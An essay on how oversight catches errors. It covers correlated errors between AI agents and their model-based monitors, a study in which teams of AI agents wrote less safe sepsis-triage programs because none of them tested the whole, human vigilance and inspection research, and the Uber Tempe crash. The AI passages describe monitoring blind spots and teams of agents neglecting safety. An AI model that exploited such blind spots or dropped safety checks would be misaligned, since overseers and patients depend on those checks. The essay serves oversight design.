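Oversight layers built from language models are likely to miss the same classes of error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors are correlated, more strongly between accurate models and between models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes grew more similar as the models became more capable. If an agent and its monitor run on the same model, the chance that both miss an error is probably higher than the product of their miss rates.

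A person and a machine can also miss the same classes of error. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* used records from Norway's breast screening programme. The 10% of examinations that the AI scored as riskiest included 93% of the cancers found at screening, but only 38% of the interval cancers, which are found between screenings, after the radiologists have found nothing. Some interval cancers probably weren't visible at the time of screening, so the comparison exaggerates how much the AI's misses overlap with the radiologists', but the two are still far from independent.

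The overlap is only partial. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 cancers that only the AI or only the human readers had missed. The cancers the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those the human readers missed. The study selected cases where the two disagreed, so it can't show how often they disagree, but it suggests that each can catch some cancers the other misses.

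### Teams of AI agents

A class of errors can also end up with no owner because of how a team divides its work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of agents running on the same model, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. The goal was to explain an earlier finding by some of the same researchers, in *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, that teams produced more useful but less aligned work across 12 tasks.

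One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Treatment cost $4,000, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 of them, which would cost $108,000. That exceeded the $100,000 budget, so the agents had to choose between the safety target and the cost limit. In the basic team, a project manager divided the work into eight modules and gave one to each of eight coders, who couldn't message one another.

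The teams' programs generally caught fewer sepsis cases than the single agents' programs. The team's average was about 59 percentage points below the single agent's for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, and about 1 point below for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance misinformation against page views, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. So a good result from one agent, or from a team on another task, doesn't show that a team will be safe.

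Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which members of a group don't do what each would have done alone. They had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the whole program on real data, noticed that it was failing patients, and tried to fix it. Averaged over the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. After controlling for those three behaviours, the gap shrank to 4 points, so the behaviours account for 84% of it. On the recommender they account for only 16%, which wasn't statistically significant.

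The 84% isn't a causal share, because the researchers assigned agents to teams at random but only observed who tested and who fixed. The model that read the transcripts also had each run's final score, which might have biased its reading, although it had to quote evidence for every behaviour it recorded.

They then tried to close the gap. The table shows the average gain in safety score over the basic team across the five models, in percentage points.

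| Change | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 4.3 |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Named safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (not significant) |
| Specification and lead together | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders, who was responsible for the safety of the finished program and could change any file. On the sepsis task, the lead restored the testing and fixing that single agents did. Mutual critique didn't reliably help on either task, whether the reviewers were separate agents, the other coders or the manager, even when their instructions emphasised the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety didn't close the gap on the sepsis task either.

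Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the lead's success to knowing the overall goal and having the authority to pursue it. In the basic team, nobody was responsible for catching errors that made the finished program miss sick patients, because each coder was responsible for only one module. A reviewer who reads one module at a time may never run the whole program, and an instruction to everyone doesn't settle which coder will run it. The safety specification seems to have worked differently, by making the agents more cautious without making them test more.

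On the recommender, however, adding a lead alone did almost nothing, and only teams with both a lead and a specification came reasonably close to the single agent. The case for naming an owner is therefore good but uneven. It gets some support from a third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, where an independent ethics lead raised the ethics score of teams running on Claude Opus 4.1 above the single agent's.

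### People paired with machines

These results may not apply to a clerk and a refund agent. The agents in each team were copies of one model and kept closely to their assigned tasks. A clerk differs from the agent, can wonder about things outside the job description, and may worry about being blamed.

People sometimes put in less effort when they check in pairs. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) calculates that two independent inspectors who each find 70% of faults should together find 91%, but notes that real inspectors are rarely independent. In one earlier study that Cymek reviews, pairs monitoring a simulated chemical plant together checked no more of the automation's decisions than one person did alone. In Cymek's own experiments, second inspectors who could see the first inspector's marks spent less time searching.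 The pairs still found more targets than people working alone, so the second check helped, though the benefit may be smaller than the calculation for independent inspectors suggests.

The best evidence on working with a machine partner comes from *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), in which 42 students looked for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and the others checked boards that a robot had apparently already inspected. The robot's marks were perfect for the first three quarters of the session, and then it missed five defects. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, and people working after the robot found 3.3.

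People missed about 15% of these defects when working alone and 34% when working after the robot. The robot missed 5.2% of all defects. Someone who measured the people and the robot separately and multiplied the miss rates would expect 0.8% of defects to get past both, but the actual figure was about 1.8%. The sample is small, and the difference appears to be significant only on a one-sided test, so the exact ratio is unreliable.

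The two groups searched for equally long, uncovered about as much of each board, and said they felt equally responsible. The students ran the test but saw less, whereas agents in the AI teams often didn't run it at all.

There is also evidence that working with a machine makes people feel more responsible. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which about 1,800 participants read about a bank employee whose team had made a harmful mistake with a loan. On a 100-point scale, they rated the employee 7 to 14 points more responsible when the teammate was an AI than when it was a person. This held even when they imagined being the employee. But the participants were judging imagined mistakes after the fact, and none of them had to find an error.

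So the lesson from the AI teams probably applies where nobody has the job of checking the whole. If one person were in charge of looking across all refunds and could stop payments, the forty claims would have an owner. Assigning the job would have done little for the students, who already had it, had the board in front of them and felt responsible for it.

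## Should an overseer watch for a few things or for everything?

Suppose the shop does put one person in charge of looking across all refunds. The job description could list three things to look for (repeated claims from one account, refunds to a newly changed bank account, and instructions hidden in customers' messages), or it could say "flag anything that looks wrong".

The first argument for a short list is that someone with forty things to look for can't give much attention to each. People also find things more easily when they know what they are looking for. And a manager can train a clerk to spot repeated claims, then test whether the clerk spots them. If all this is right, each overseer should watch for only a few classes of error.

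The argument for telling an overseer to watch for everything is that no list is complete. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, agree with Foster that nobody can list in advance everything an AI agent might do, and add that nobody can list all the ways it might fail. Organisations often keep a person in the process because a person might notice something that nobody thought of. A short list may also teach the overseer to ignore everything else, and they would then do the same job as an automated check, more slowly and at greater expense.

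Most of these premises are claims about perception. Psychologists have tested them, mainly on people searching medical scans and X-rays of luggage.

### Knowing what to look for

In *The invisible breast cancer*, Williams, Carrigan and colleagues (2021) asked 50 radiologists, half of them still in training, to mark every lung nodule of at least 3 mm on a series of chest scans. The last scan also showed swollen lymph nodes and a breast mass 9.1 cm across. The researchers asked about these afterwards and found that 66% of the radiologists had missed the mass and 30% the swollen nodes. Another 30 radiologists then looked at the same scan with a checklist that named both problems among other possible findings. One (3%) missed the mass and three (10%) missed the nodes.

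The two groups weren't fully comparable. The second group worked online, saw two scans instead of seven, and ticked boxes instead of searching for nodules one by one, so a lighter workload may explain part of the gap. More of them were fully qualified, but that probably matters little, because years of experience didn't predict who missed the mass in the first group. The checklist doesn't seem to have made people guess, since nobody reported either problem on a normal scan.

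A review by Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, describes a similar result with MRI scans of 60 patients known to have lesions. In routine readings, neuroradiologists missed the lesions in 21 patients (35%). Two radiologists who were told to look for that kind of lesion missed them in an average of 4.5 patients (about 8%).

So telling overseers which error to look for helps a great deal, but each extra error they look for can make the search less effective. Menneer, Stroud and colleagues (2012), in *Search for two categories of target produces fewer fixations to target-color items*, report that searching an X-ray for metal weapons and home-made bombs at the same time is less effective than searching for each separately. According to a University of Southampton project summary, *visual search for multiple targets*, practice doesn't remove the loss of accuracy.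 Eye movements suggest this happens because people with two targets in mind have a vaguer idea of each, and waste time looking at objects that resemble neither. The project recommends that screeners specialise in one type of threat, though an airport that did this would need more screeners or have longer queues.

The number of classes an overseer can handle probably depends on how hard each one is to spot. The radiologists succeeded with a checklist of several problems, but a 9 cm mass is easy to see once somebody thinks of it, while a bomb in a crowded suitcase may be hard to see even then. So there is no good reason to set one number for every job.

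Vague targets are harder to find than specific ones. Wolfe, Soce and Schill (2017), in *How did I miss that?*, had 12 people search for specific objects and, at the same time, for anything in certain categories. When the two kinds of target were equally common, people missed 9% of the specific objects and 23% of the category members. When category members were rarer, the figures were 5% and 37.5%. "Anything that looks wrong" is about as broad as a category can be, so a clerk told to look for it could well miss even more.

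### Rare errors and long watches

In most of these experiments the target appears often. Real errors may be far rarer, as in breast screening, where *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the rate at three or four cancers per 1,000 women. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the images did.

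Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the test with 20 young adults, who looked for a tool among toys, fruit, clothes and birds on 1,400 displays. Ten of them could not change an answer, and their miss rate rose from 10% when half the displays contained a tool to 31% when 2% did. The other ten could press a key to reverse their previous answer, and after corrections they missed only 10% of the rarest tools. Many of the original misses were therefore slips, in which someone saw the tool but had already pressed "no".

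An undo button may be an easy improvement for someone who makes a decision every few seconds. It would probably do less for a radiologist, who may spend a minute on each scan, as Fleck and Mitroff recognised. They also cited a 2003 study that found no significant effect of rarity on radiologists' accuracy, but later work has found one. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, the effect occurs in trained radiologists, airport security officers and drivers, and is hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an attempt to reduce it in seven ways, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only adding bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also raised false alarms.

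Rare items on a long list are especially easy to miss. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analysed millions of searches in Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for banned items in luggage. Of the 78 banned items, 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found these 27% of the time they appeared, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Stephen Mitroff, one of the researchers, said that players seemed to adjust to how often each item appeared. If overseers do the same, they will pay very little attention to the rarest classes on a long list, even though they have a duty to look for them.

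Long watches are another problem. In Norman Mackworth's experiments, published in 1948, people watched a pointer like a clock hand for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of them after the first half hour. Later researchers called this the vigilance decrement. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that a signal in a vigilance experiment soon disappears, while a scan in medical screening stays on the display until the reader moves on. Mackworth's result therefore applies better to someone who watches a live feed than to a clerk who reads files.

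Boredom may link the two problems. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a T among Ls on 1,420 displays. The T appeared on 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity. The researchers relied on people's own reports and couldn't control whose minds wandered, and a target that appears 10% of the time is still much more common than a cancer in screening. But if they are right, a shorter list won't help an overseer who has stopped paying attention. It could make the problem worse, because looking for one rare thing all day leaves the overseer with very little to do.

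People easily stop paying attention to reliable machines. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation complacency, or checking an automated system less than one should, arises mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and practice alone doesn't remove it. A short list of things to watch for would leave an overseer less to check, but it wouldn't remove competing tasks or distractions such as the phone used by the operator in Tempe.

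### What people miss while they look for something else

The best-known evidence that a narrow task makes people overlook other things comes from Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013). They asked 24 radiologists to look for lung nodules and put a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, in the last set of scans. Twenty of the radiologists (83%) didn't notice it, though eye tracking showed that more than half of those twenty had looked straight at it. All 25 participants without medical training missed it too. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something fully visible but unexpected while attending to another task.

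A radiologist could fairly say that finding gorillas isn't part of the job. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, similarly defend fingerprint analysts, who were more likely than novices to miss a large gorilla in a print. They take this as a sign of expertise, because experts filter out what doesn't matter to the comparison. Missing the breast mass is harder to excuse, since radiologists are supposed to report a mass like that whatever the reason for the scan.

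Tools that direct people's attention can have the same effect. In an experiment described by Hults and colleagues, 32 surgeons and trainees steered a camera through a model of a head. Some had a display that outlined hidden anatomy over the picture. That group steered more accurately, but only 1 of the 15 noticed either a stray screw or a misplaced optic nerve, compared with 12 of the 17 who had the ordinary display. A refund screen that highlighted suspicious amounts might likewise help a clerk catch those amounts but make the clerk more likely to miss other problems.

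A narrower brief doesn't always have this effect. In another study in the review, radiologists learned that a patient would donate either a liver or a kidney. They searched the relevant organ more thoroughly, but found no more abnormalities in it than in the other one. The result might differ because knowing why someone ordered a scan constrains a search less than an instruction to mark nodules. The radiologists also saw several abnormalities during the study, so they may have come to expect them anywhere.

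Hults and colleagues doubt that many of the 14 medical papers they reviewed measured inattentional blindness at all. Some participants may have half expected the object, and others may have seen it and forgotten. The cause makes no difference to a patient with a missed tumour, but it affects the remedy. Tests of attention and memory predict how well people search for things they know about, but a meta-analysis of 38 articles, which the review cites, found that they barely predict who will notice something unexpected. So a manager can hire and train people to check for listed problems, but has no obvious way to pick people who will notice unlisted ones.

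Experience can still help. In a simulated traffic stop that Hults and colleagues mention, about 58% of police trainees failed to notice a gun on the dashboard, compared with 33% of experienced officers. The officers may have known where a threat was likely to be. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* observes that radiologists usually notice unexpected findings because they have learned which ones to look for, and they may have a search routine for them.

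The two positions are less opposed than they seem, because an expert told to watch for everything may really be checking for a long list of specific problems learned over years. A clerk who started on Monday with orders to "flag anything odd" doesn't yet have the list that a clerk builds up over a decade of handling refunds.

### Whether overseeing erodes skill

If the open instruction depends on experience, it matters whether the job preserves that experience. Mitchell and colleagues argue that work with AI agents wears it away, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". Building on Bainbridge's argument about plant operators, they say that as the agent does more, the person practises less, loses track of what is happening, and is least prepared for the rare moment when they have to step in.

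They also describe a possible feedback loop. Suppose a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve anything that reads smoothly. The training then rewards smooth, simplified summaries, which lead users to review the next one even less carefully.

Their position paper has no experiment of its own, so the claim depends on the studies it cites. In one, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied endoscopists in several centres before and after they began using AI in colonoscopies. In procedures without AI, the share of patients in whom they found at least one precancerous growth fell from about 28% to 22%. Another study found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. A third found that experienced software developers supervising coding agents tended to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and to assume that code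 was correct if it passed its tests.

The endoscopists and essay writers were using AI to help with their own work rather than overseeing a system that works by itself. The endoscopist study was also observational, so a change in patients or workload might explain some of the decline. The developers did oversee agents, but their shortcuts don't show that they lost skill, because someone who skims may still be able to find the bug when they have a reason to look. None of the three studies ran a direct test, which would involve planting errors in an agent's work and measuring how many the same overseers caught before and after several months in the job, with a comparison group that did the work by hand.

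Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise, often over many steps and in real time. This is a good reason to think overseeing agents is harder than using a search engine, but it doesn't show that people get worse at it over time.

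Their claim is still plausible, and several of their remedies would be worth trying even if it were exaggerated. They propose enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and having reviewers record their own judgment before they see the agent's. These address different problems. A break may restore a reviewer's attention, for example, but not a skill they haven't used in two years.

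If overseers' skills do fade, that will hurt their ability to watch for everything more than their ability to check a list. Someone who has never handled a refund can still count claims per account, but noticing that a customer's story doesn't fit how couriers work requires experience with couriers.

### When a detection duty is real

The experiments show that an overseer who knows about a duty, sees the evidence and has time to examine it also needs the skill to recognise the error, and that the error rate must be one the organisation can tolerate. The radiologists looking for lung nodules had the breast mass on the screen, worked at their own pace and had the right training, but two thirds of them missed it. A hospital that relied on lung-nodule readings to catch breast cancer would be giving its radiologists a duty they would mostly fail to carry out.

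The error rate includes false alarms as well as misses. In-Mind notes that human overseers sometimes introduce errors into AI outputs that were accurate or fair. In its example, a fictional diagnostic tool called DocBot is right 90% of the time and doctors are right 80% of the time, which raises the question of how often the doctors could tell which of DocBot's diagnoses were wrong.

To see how false alarms affect the choice between a list and an open instruction, suppose the shop's clerk checks 2,000 small refunds a month, and 20 of them are undeserved claims for $45. Each false alarm costs $10 in staff time and goodwill. The value of the check, before the clerk's wages, is

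(errors caught × $45) − (false alarms × $10).

With a short list, the clerk catches 14 of the 20 and wrongly flags 1% of the other 1,980, which is about 20. The catches save $630 and the false flags cost $200, so the check is worth $430. With an instruction to flag anything odd, the clerk catches 6 and wrongly flags 4%, or about 79. The catches then save $270 and the false flags cost $790, for a loss of $520. These figures are invented, and they leave out the main attraction of the open instruction, that it might catch something much bigger. Catching a single $5,000 fraud that the short list would have missed would reverse the result for that month.

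The tolerable miss rate depends on the harm and on who else is checking. Missing 30% of $45 claims may be acceptable, while an airport that missed 30% of bombs would need other layers of security. In either case, someone has to measure the rate. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output and recording whether the reviewer catches them, though they warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance. Planted errors may be more useful for measuring detection than for improving it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases didn't improve sensitivity over having two readers.

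A listed duty is much easier to measure with planted cases, because the manager can plant repeated claims every month and count how many the clerk finds. A planted surprise works only once, as Hults and colleagues point out about gorillas. After that, the clerk knows to look for it and the manager has to invent another.

### One narrow watcher and one open brief

The shop could also give the two duties to different people. One clerk would watch for a few listed classes at working speed. Somebody else, with no queue to clear, would be free to look into anything that seemed strange. Hults and colleagues suggest something similar for medicine, where people with different expectations or goals would do an additional review.

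Another experiment in their review gives this some support. It had 73 surgeons and surgical residents watch a video of an operation with a swab visible at the edge of the picture. Of those who had to count the movements of two instruments, 8% noticed the swab. Of those who simply watched, 47% did. Having no other task made a very large difference, but more than half of the people with nothing else to do still missed the swab. (About 90% of both groups noticed a stray suture in the centre of the picture.)

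The two people should probably work separately. In the shop, the person with the open brief would look at refunds before seeing what the clerk has flagged. Riggs concludes in a thesis that people who search X-rays with a partner should actively ignore the partner's target, and that pairs who search open ground should work independently. Pairs who searched together were among the failed remedies for rare targets, but both partners had the same target, so that result is weak evidence about split duties.

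The second person, working one eight-hour day a week at $30 an hour, costs about $1,000 a month. That is less than the $1,800 the shop lost on the forty claims, but in many months the person may find nothing, and a manager will be tempted to cut the job. The person will also turn up false leads. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* makes the same point about medicine, where many incidental findings need no action but can still cause worry and unnecessary treatment.

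Any kind of problem the open review finds should then become somebody's listed duty. Once a person has noticed the forty claims, a simple rule that counts refunds per account can catch similar cases. If every new kind of problem went to the clerk, the short list would soon be long, and its rarest entries would get little attention. A shop too small for a second person could have the clerk do the open review on a separate afternoon, with the queue closed and the usual list put away. The clerk would bring the same habits to both jobs, so this would probably catch less than Hults and colleagues' reviewer with different expectations, but it would take only an afternoon.

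## Safety drivers and remote staff in automated cars

The operators of Uber's automated test cars in Arizona had to watch the road for anything that might go wrong while travelling at up to 45 mph, and also record certain kinds of event on a tablet. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of these cars hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency, reconstructed the crash in enough detail to show which errors the operator had to catch and how much help the operator had.

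### What each level of automation asks of a person

Carmakers and regulators usually describe automation using six levels defined by SAE International, an engineering standards body. Each level implies what the person in the car is responsible for detecting.

| Level | What the car does | What the person must notice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns or intervenes briefly at most | Everything |
| 1 | Steers or controls its speed | Everything |
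| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | Everything, including the car's mistakes |
| 3 | Drives itself in limited conditions | A takeover request, or an obvious fault in the car |
| 4 | Drives itself in limited conditions and can stop safely without help | Nothing while the system is driving |
| 5 | Drives itself everywhere | Nothing |

The driver's job changes most between Levels 2 and 3. If a Level 2 car fails to react to a stopped lorry, the driver has to notice the lorry. A Level 3 driver may look away from the road until the car issues a takeover request, a signal that a person must resume driving (UK law calls it a transition demand).

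The levels describe finished cars, so they are a poor guide to a test driver's job. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber intended its system to reach Level 4. But the system was still in development and Uber expected it to fail sometimes, so the operator had to watch the road constantly, as a Level 2 driver does.

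### The operator's four tasks

Once the automated system was on, Uber's procedures required the operator to:

- monitor the road and the system
- take control in an emergency to avoid a collision
- keep both hands hovering above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake
- detect unusual events, on the road or in the system's behaviour, and report them on the tablet

The NTSB's documents describe the duty to take control in two ways. A footnote in the main report says that Uber expected operators to intervene only if a collision was truly imminent, not because the software had made an error or misclassified an object. But the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* says that operators had to be ready to take control "for any reason", such as the car running a red light, drifting into another lane or leaving its planned route. The footnote may apply only to emergencies.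 Even so, an operator who followed the broader version would brake for a pedestrian at the first doubt, while one who followed the narrower version would wait to see whether the car was going to brake, and at 44 mph the car travels 32 feet in half a second.

The operators' job included watching for pedestrians who crossed outside a crosswalk. Their three-week training included a closed course with motorised dummies as pedestrians, some of them jaywalking. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers while the system was driving.

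The software had no equivalent training. It assigned each object a likely goal, such as following a lane, but never assigned a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. It could still predict such a crossing from the person's movements, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

### From detection to impact

The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away, but the software didn't recognise an emergency until 1.2 seconds before. The table combines the car's data with video of the operator.

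| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Nothing detected yet | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman, classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as "other" and predicts that she will stay still | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, then predicts that it will continue along the next lane | Looking down |
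| 1.5 | Returns to "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Returns to "bicycle", now in the car's path; recognises an emergency and suppresses braking | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer left |

Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it discarded its record of where the object had been. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, most of which seemed to be standing still or travelling along the next lane, and it never classified her as a pedestrian.

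What happened in the last 1.2 seconds followed from a rule about braking, which NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* sets out. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which the car could avoid a collision only by braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g) or by changing its braking force faster than 5 m/s³. In these situations Uber relied mainly on the operator, and the software followed three steps:

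1. It suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. It gave the operator no signal that this was happening.
2. If the hazard was still there after the second, and braking within the limits could prevent a collision, it braked up to the limits.
3. If braking within the limits couldn't prevent a collision, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. It didn't brake hard merely to soften the impact.

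Uber's reason was the risk of false alarms, since an experimental system that brakes hard for a plastic bag can cause a crash. Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. These figures give Uber's concern some support, but they don't show how often the test car had braked needlessly.

The limit on how quickly the braking force could change, 5 m/s³, also meant that the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum permitted braking of 7 m/s². Only 1.2 seconds remained before the impact when the software recognised the emergency, so the car couldn't have reached that maximum even if it had started braking immediately.

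An alert 1.2 seconds before the crash would not have left the operator much time. About 19 minutes earlier, the car had signalled that the automated system was switching off, and the operator took control three seconds later. A person can react faster than that in an emergency, but an operator who isn't watching the road needs much more than 1.2 seconds of warning.

The operator's duty therefore depended on seeing the woman without help. The NTSB found that the streetlights lit her path well enough and that nothing blocked the view. In a test four days later, a police officer driving slowly saw a colleague in similar clothes from 637 feet away. (The officer knew what to look for, so this shows that the woman was visible, not that most drivers would have noticed her from that distance.)

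Drivers don't usually scan beyond their own lane in a curve, so even an attentive driver might not have noticed her until the car left a bend, when it was 243 feet from her and 3.9 seconds from impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice her and start to respond. The lower figure seems low. Full braking from 44 mph takes about 70 feet, so a driver who did nothing for 2.5 seconds after the bend could still have stopped in time.

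The operator was streaming a television show on a phone. While the car was moving, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down at the console, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes. The operator was later prosecuted.

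### The layers that Uber took away

The car was a Volvo XC90 with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber considered these features incompatible with Uber's system because the radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. Without any help from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 of the variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so these results are probably optimistic. But Thatcham Research, a British car-safety centre, repeated the crash with a dummy on a closed course, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably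 before hitting it.

Volvo's emergency braking system would have been an especially useful second layer because boredom, the operator's main weakness, couldn't affect it. The operator had made 73 trips round the same route with the automated driving system in control.

Uber also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one in autumn 2017. Until then, one person had sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over, while the other recorded events on a laptop, called out road signs and identified abnormal driving by the car. After fitting a tablet that made recording easier, Uber merged the two jobs, which allowed it to run more cars with the same staff. The Tempe operator had started out as the second crew member and switched to working alone on 25 October.

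Recording an event took only one or two taps, but the driver now had to look away from the road to do it. The car also lost a second observer, whose presence, as the NTSB points out, reminded the driver of their responsibilities. Someone in the passenger seat might not have seen the pedestrian, but would probably have noticed the driver watching a television show.

The remaining check on operators was supervision. Every car had a camera facing the driver's seat, and the Tempe site had 16 supervisors for 254 operators. The supervisors rarely looked at the video, and usually did so only after somebody had reported a possible infraction. Uber encouraged operators to report one another, but after autumn 2017 operators were normally alone in the car.

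Uber had good reason to suspect a wider problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, its few checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Uber kept records only of checks that found an infraction, so the share of checks that found one is unknown. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of the Tempe operator before the crash.

### Which errors had an owner

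The table below sorts the failures in Tempe by who had the duty to detect them. The classes are not the NTSB's own.

| Error class | Who had the duty | What they had to work with |
|---|---|---|
| Car fails to react to a jaywalker | Operator | Training, a clear view and at least 2 seconds, but no early alert and no second person |
| Emergency that needs hard braking | Operator | No signal during the first second |
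| Software loses track of an object | Nobody in the car | A tablet that showed only the route and the car's movement |
| Braking to soften an unavoidable crash | Operator, on paper | About 1 second, too little for most people |
| Operator stops watching the road | Supervisors, on paper | Video that they rarely opened |

The operator was responsible for catching the jaywalker. The operator knew that people jaywalked, could have seen this pedestrian and had time to stop, and so failed to do an assigned job by using a phone. But Uber supported that job badly. It asked one person to watch a system that rarely failed, on a route its fleet had driven about 50,000 times, although decades of research had shown that people are poor at this kind of monitoring.

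No one was effectively responsible for catching the last three classes. The operator couldn't have known that the software was discarding the woman's path every time it reclassified her, because the screen didn't show it. Engineers could find such a fault in recorded data, but only after the drive.

In theory, the operator was responsible for softening the impact, since the software wasn't allowed to. This duty made sense only if the operator had already seen the hazard and begun to react. Once the software detected the emergency, neither it nor a distracted operator would brake hard. The operator first braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

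Uber's rule was based on the assumption that operators would be most useful when the software had failed to foresee a danger. This had some basis, because people recognise a woman with a bicycle far more reliably than Uber's software did. But the rule made operators responsible for the errors that left them the least time to respond, and Uber never staged hazards on the road to measure how often operators caught them.

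### What changed after the crash

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Its changes reassigned responsibility for catching several of the errors in the table.

- **Volvo's warning and braking stayed on.** Uber changed the frequency of its own radars and worked with Volvo on a rule for conflicting brake commands. Both technical obstacles were gone within nine months.
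- **Uber's software stopped suppressing emergency braking.** It could now brake hard to soften a crash, and it could build up to 7 m/s² in about a third of a second instead of 1.4 seconds.
- **The software kept an object's history** when its classification changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would jaywalk.
- **Two people rode in each car again.** The one in the driver's seat watched the road, while the other did the recording and served as a second monitor.
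- **A new camera watched the driver's eyes.** If the driver looked away for several seconds, it sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor.

Uber also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two.

The camera improved coverage most for the class that had been covered worst. Supervisors no longer had to decide to open a video, because the system sent them the relevant moments. It would still miss a glance away from the road of one or two seconds, and a person can face the road while thinking about something else.

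Uber replayed the sensor data from Tempe through its newer software and reported that the software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. This is good evidence that Uber had fixed the fault that killed her, but a replay of a known crash can't show how the software would handle a hazard nobody had thought of. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it stopped suppressing braking. But it was testing at 25 mph, and needless braking could be a bigger problem at the 45 mph Uber had used in Tempe.

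### Rules for test drivers

SAE had published guidelines for testing Level 3 to 5 prototypes on public roads, called J3018, in 2015, before the crash. According to the NTSB, the guidelines assume that a person in the car supervises the test, and they cover operator training and oversight, route selection and the conditions for switching the system off. They contain no performance criteria. In 2019 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group, added recommendations on how to select, train and supervise test drivers.

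State rules varied widely when the NTSB reported in 2019. Arizona, where the Tempe crash happened, held test cars with an operator inside only to the rules for ordinary traffic. California required specialised training and an operator who actively monitored the car. Pennsylvania's guidance, which the crash had strongly influenced, called for either a second person at speeds above 25 mph or enhanced training for a single operator. All six companies testing there used two people.

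These rules mostly concern who sits in the car and how well prepared they are. A company could follow them without knowing what share of its software's errors its operators catch. Seeding errors is harder on a public road than in a refund queue, but a company could run the test on a closed course. It could release dummies in front of the car without warning, several hours into a shift, and count how often the operator brakes.

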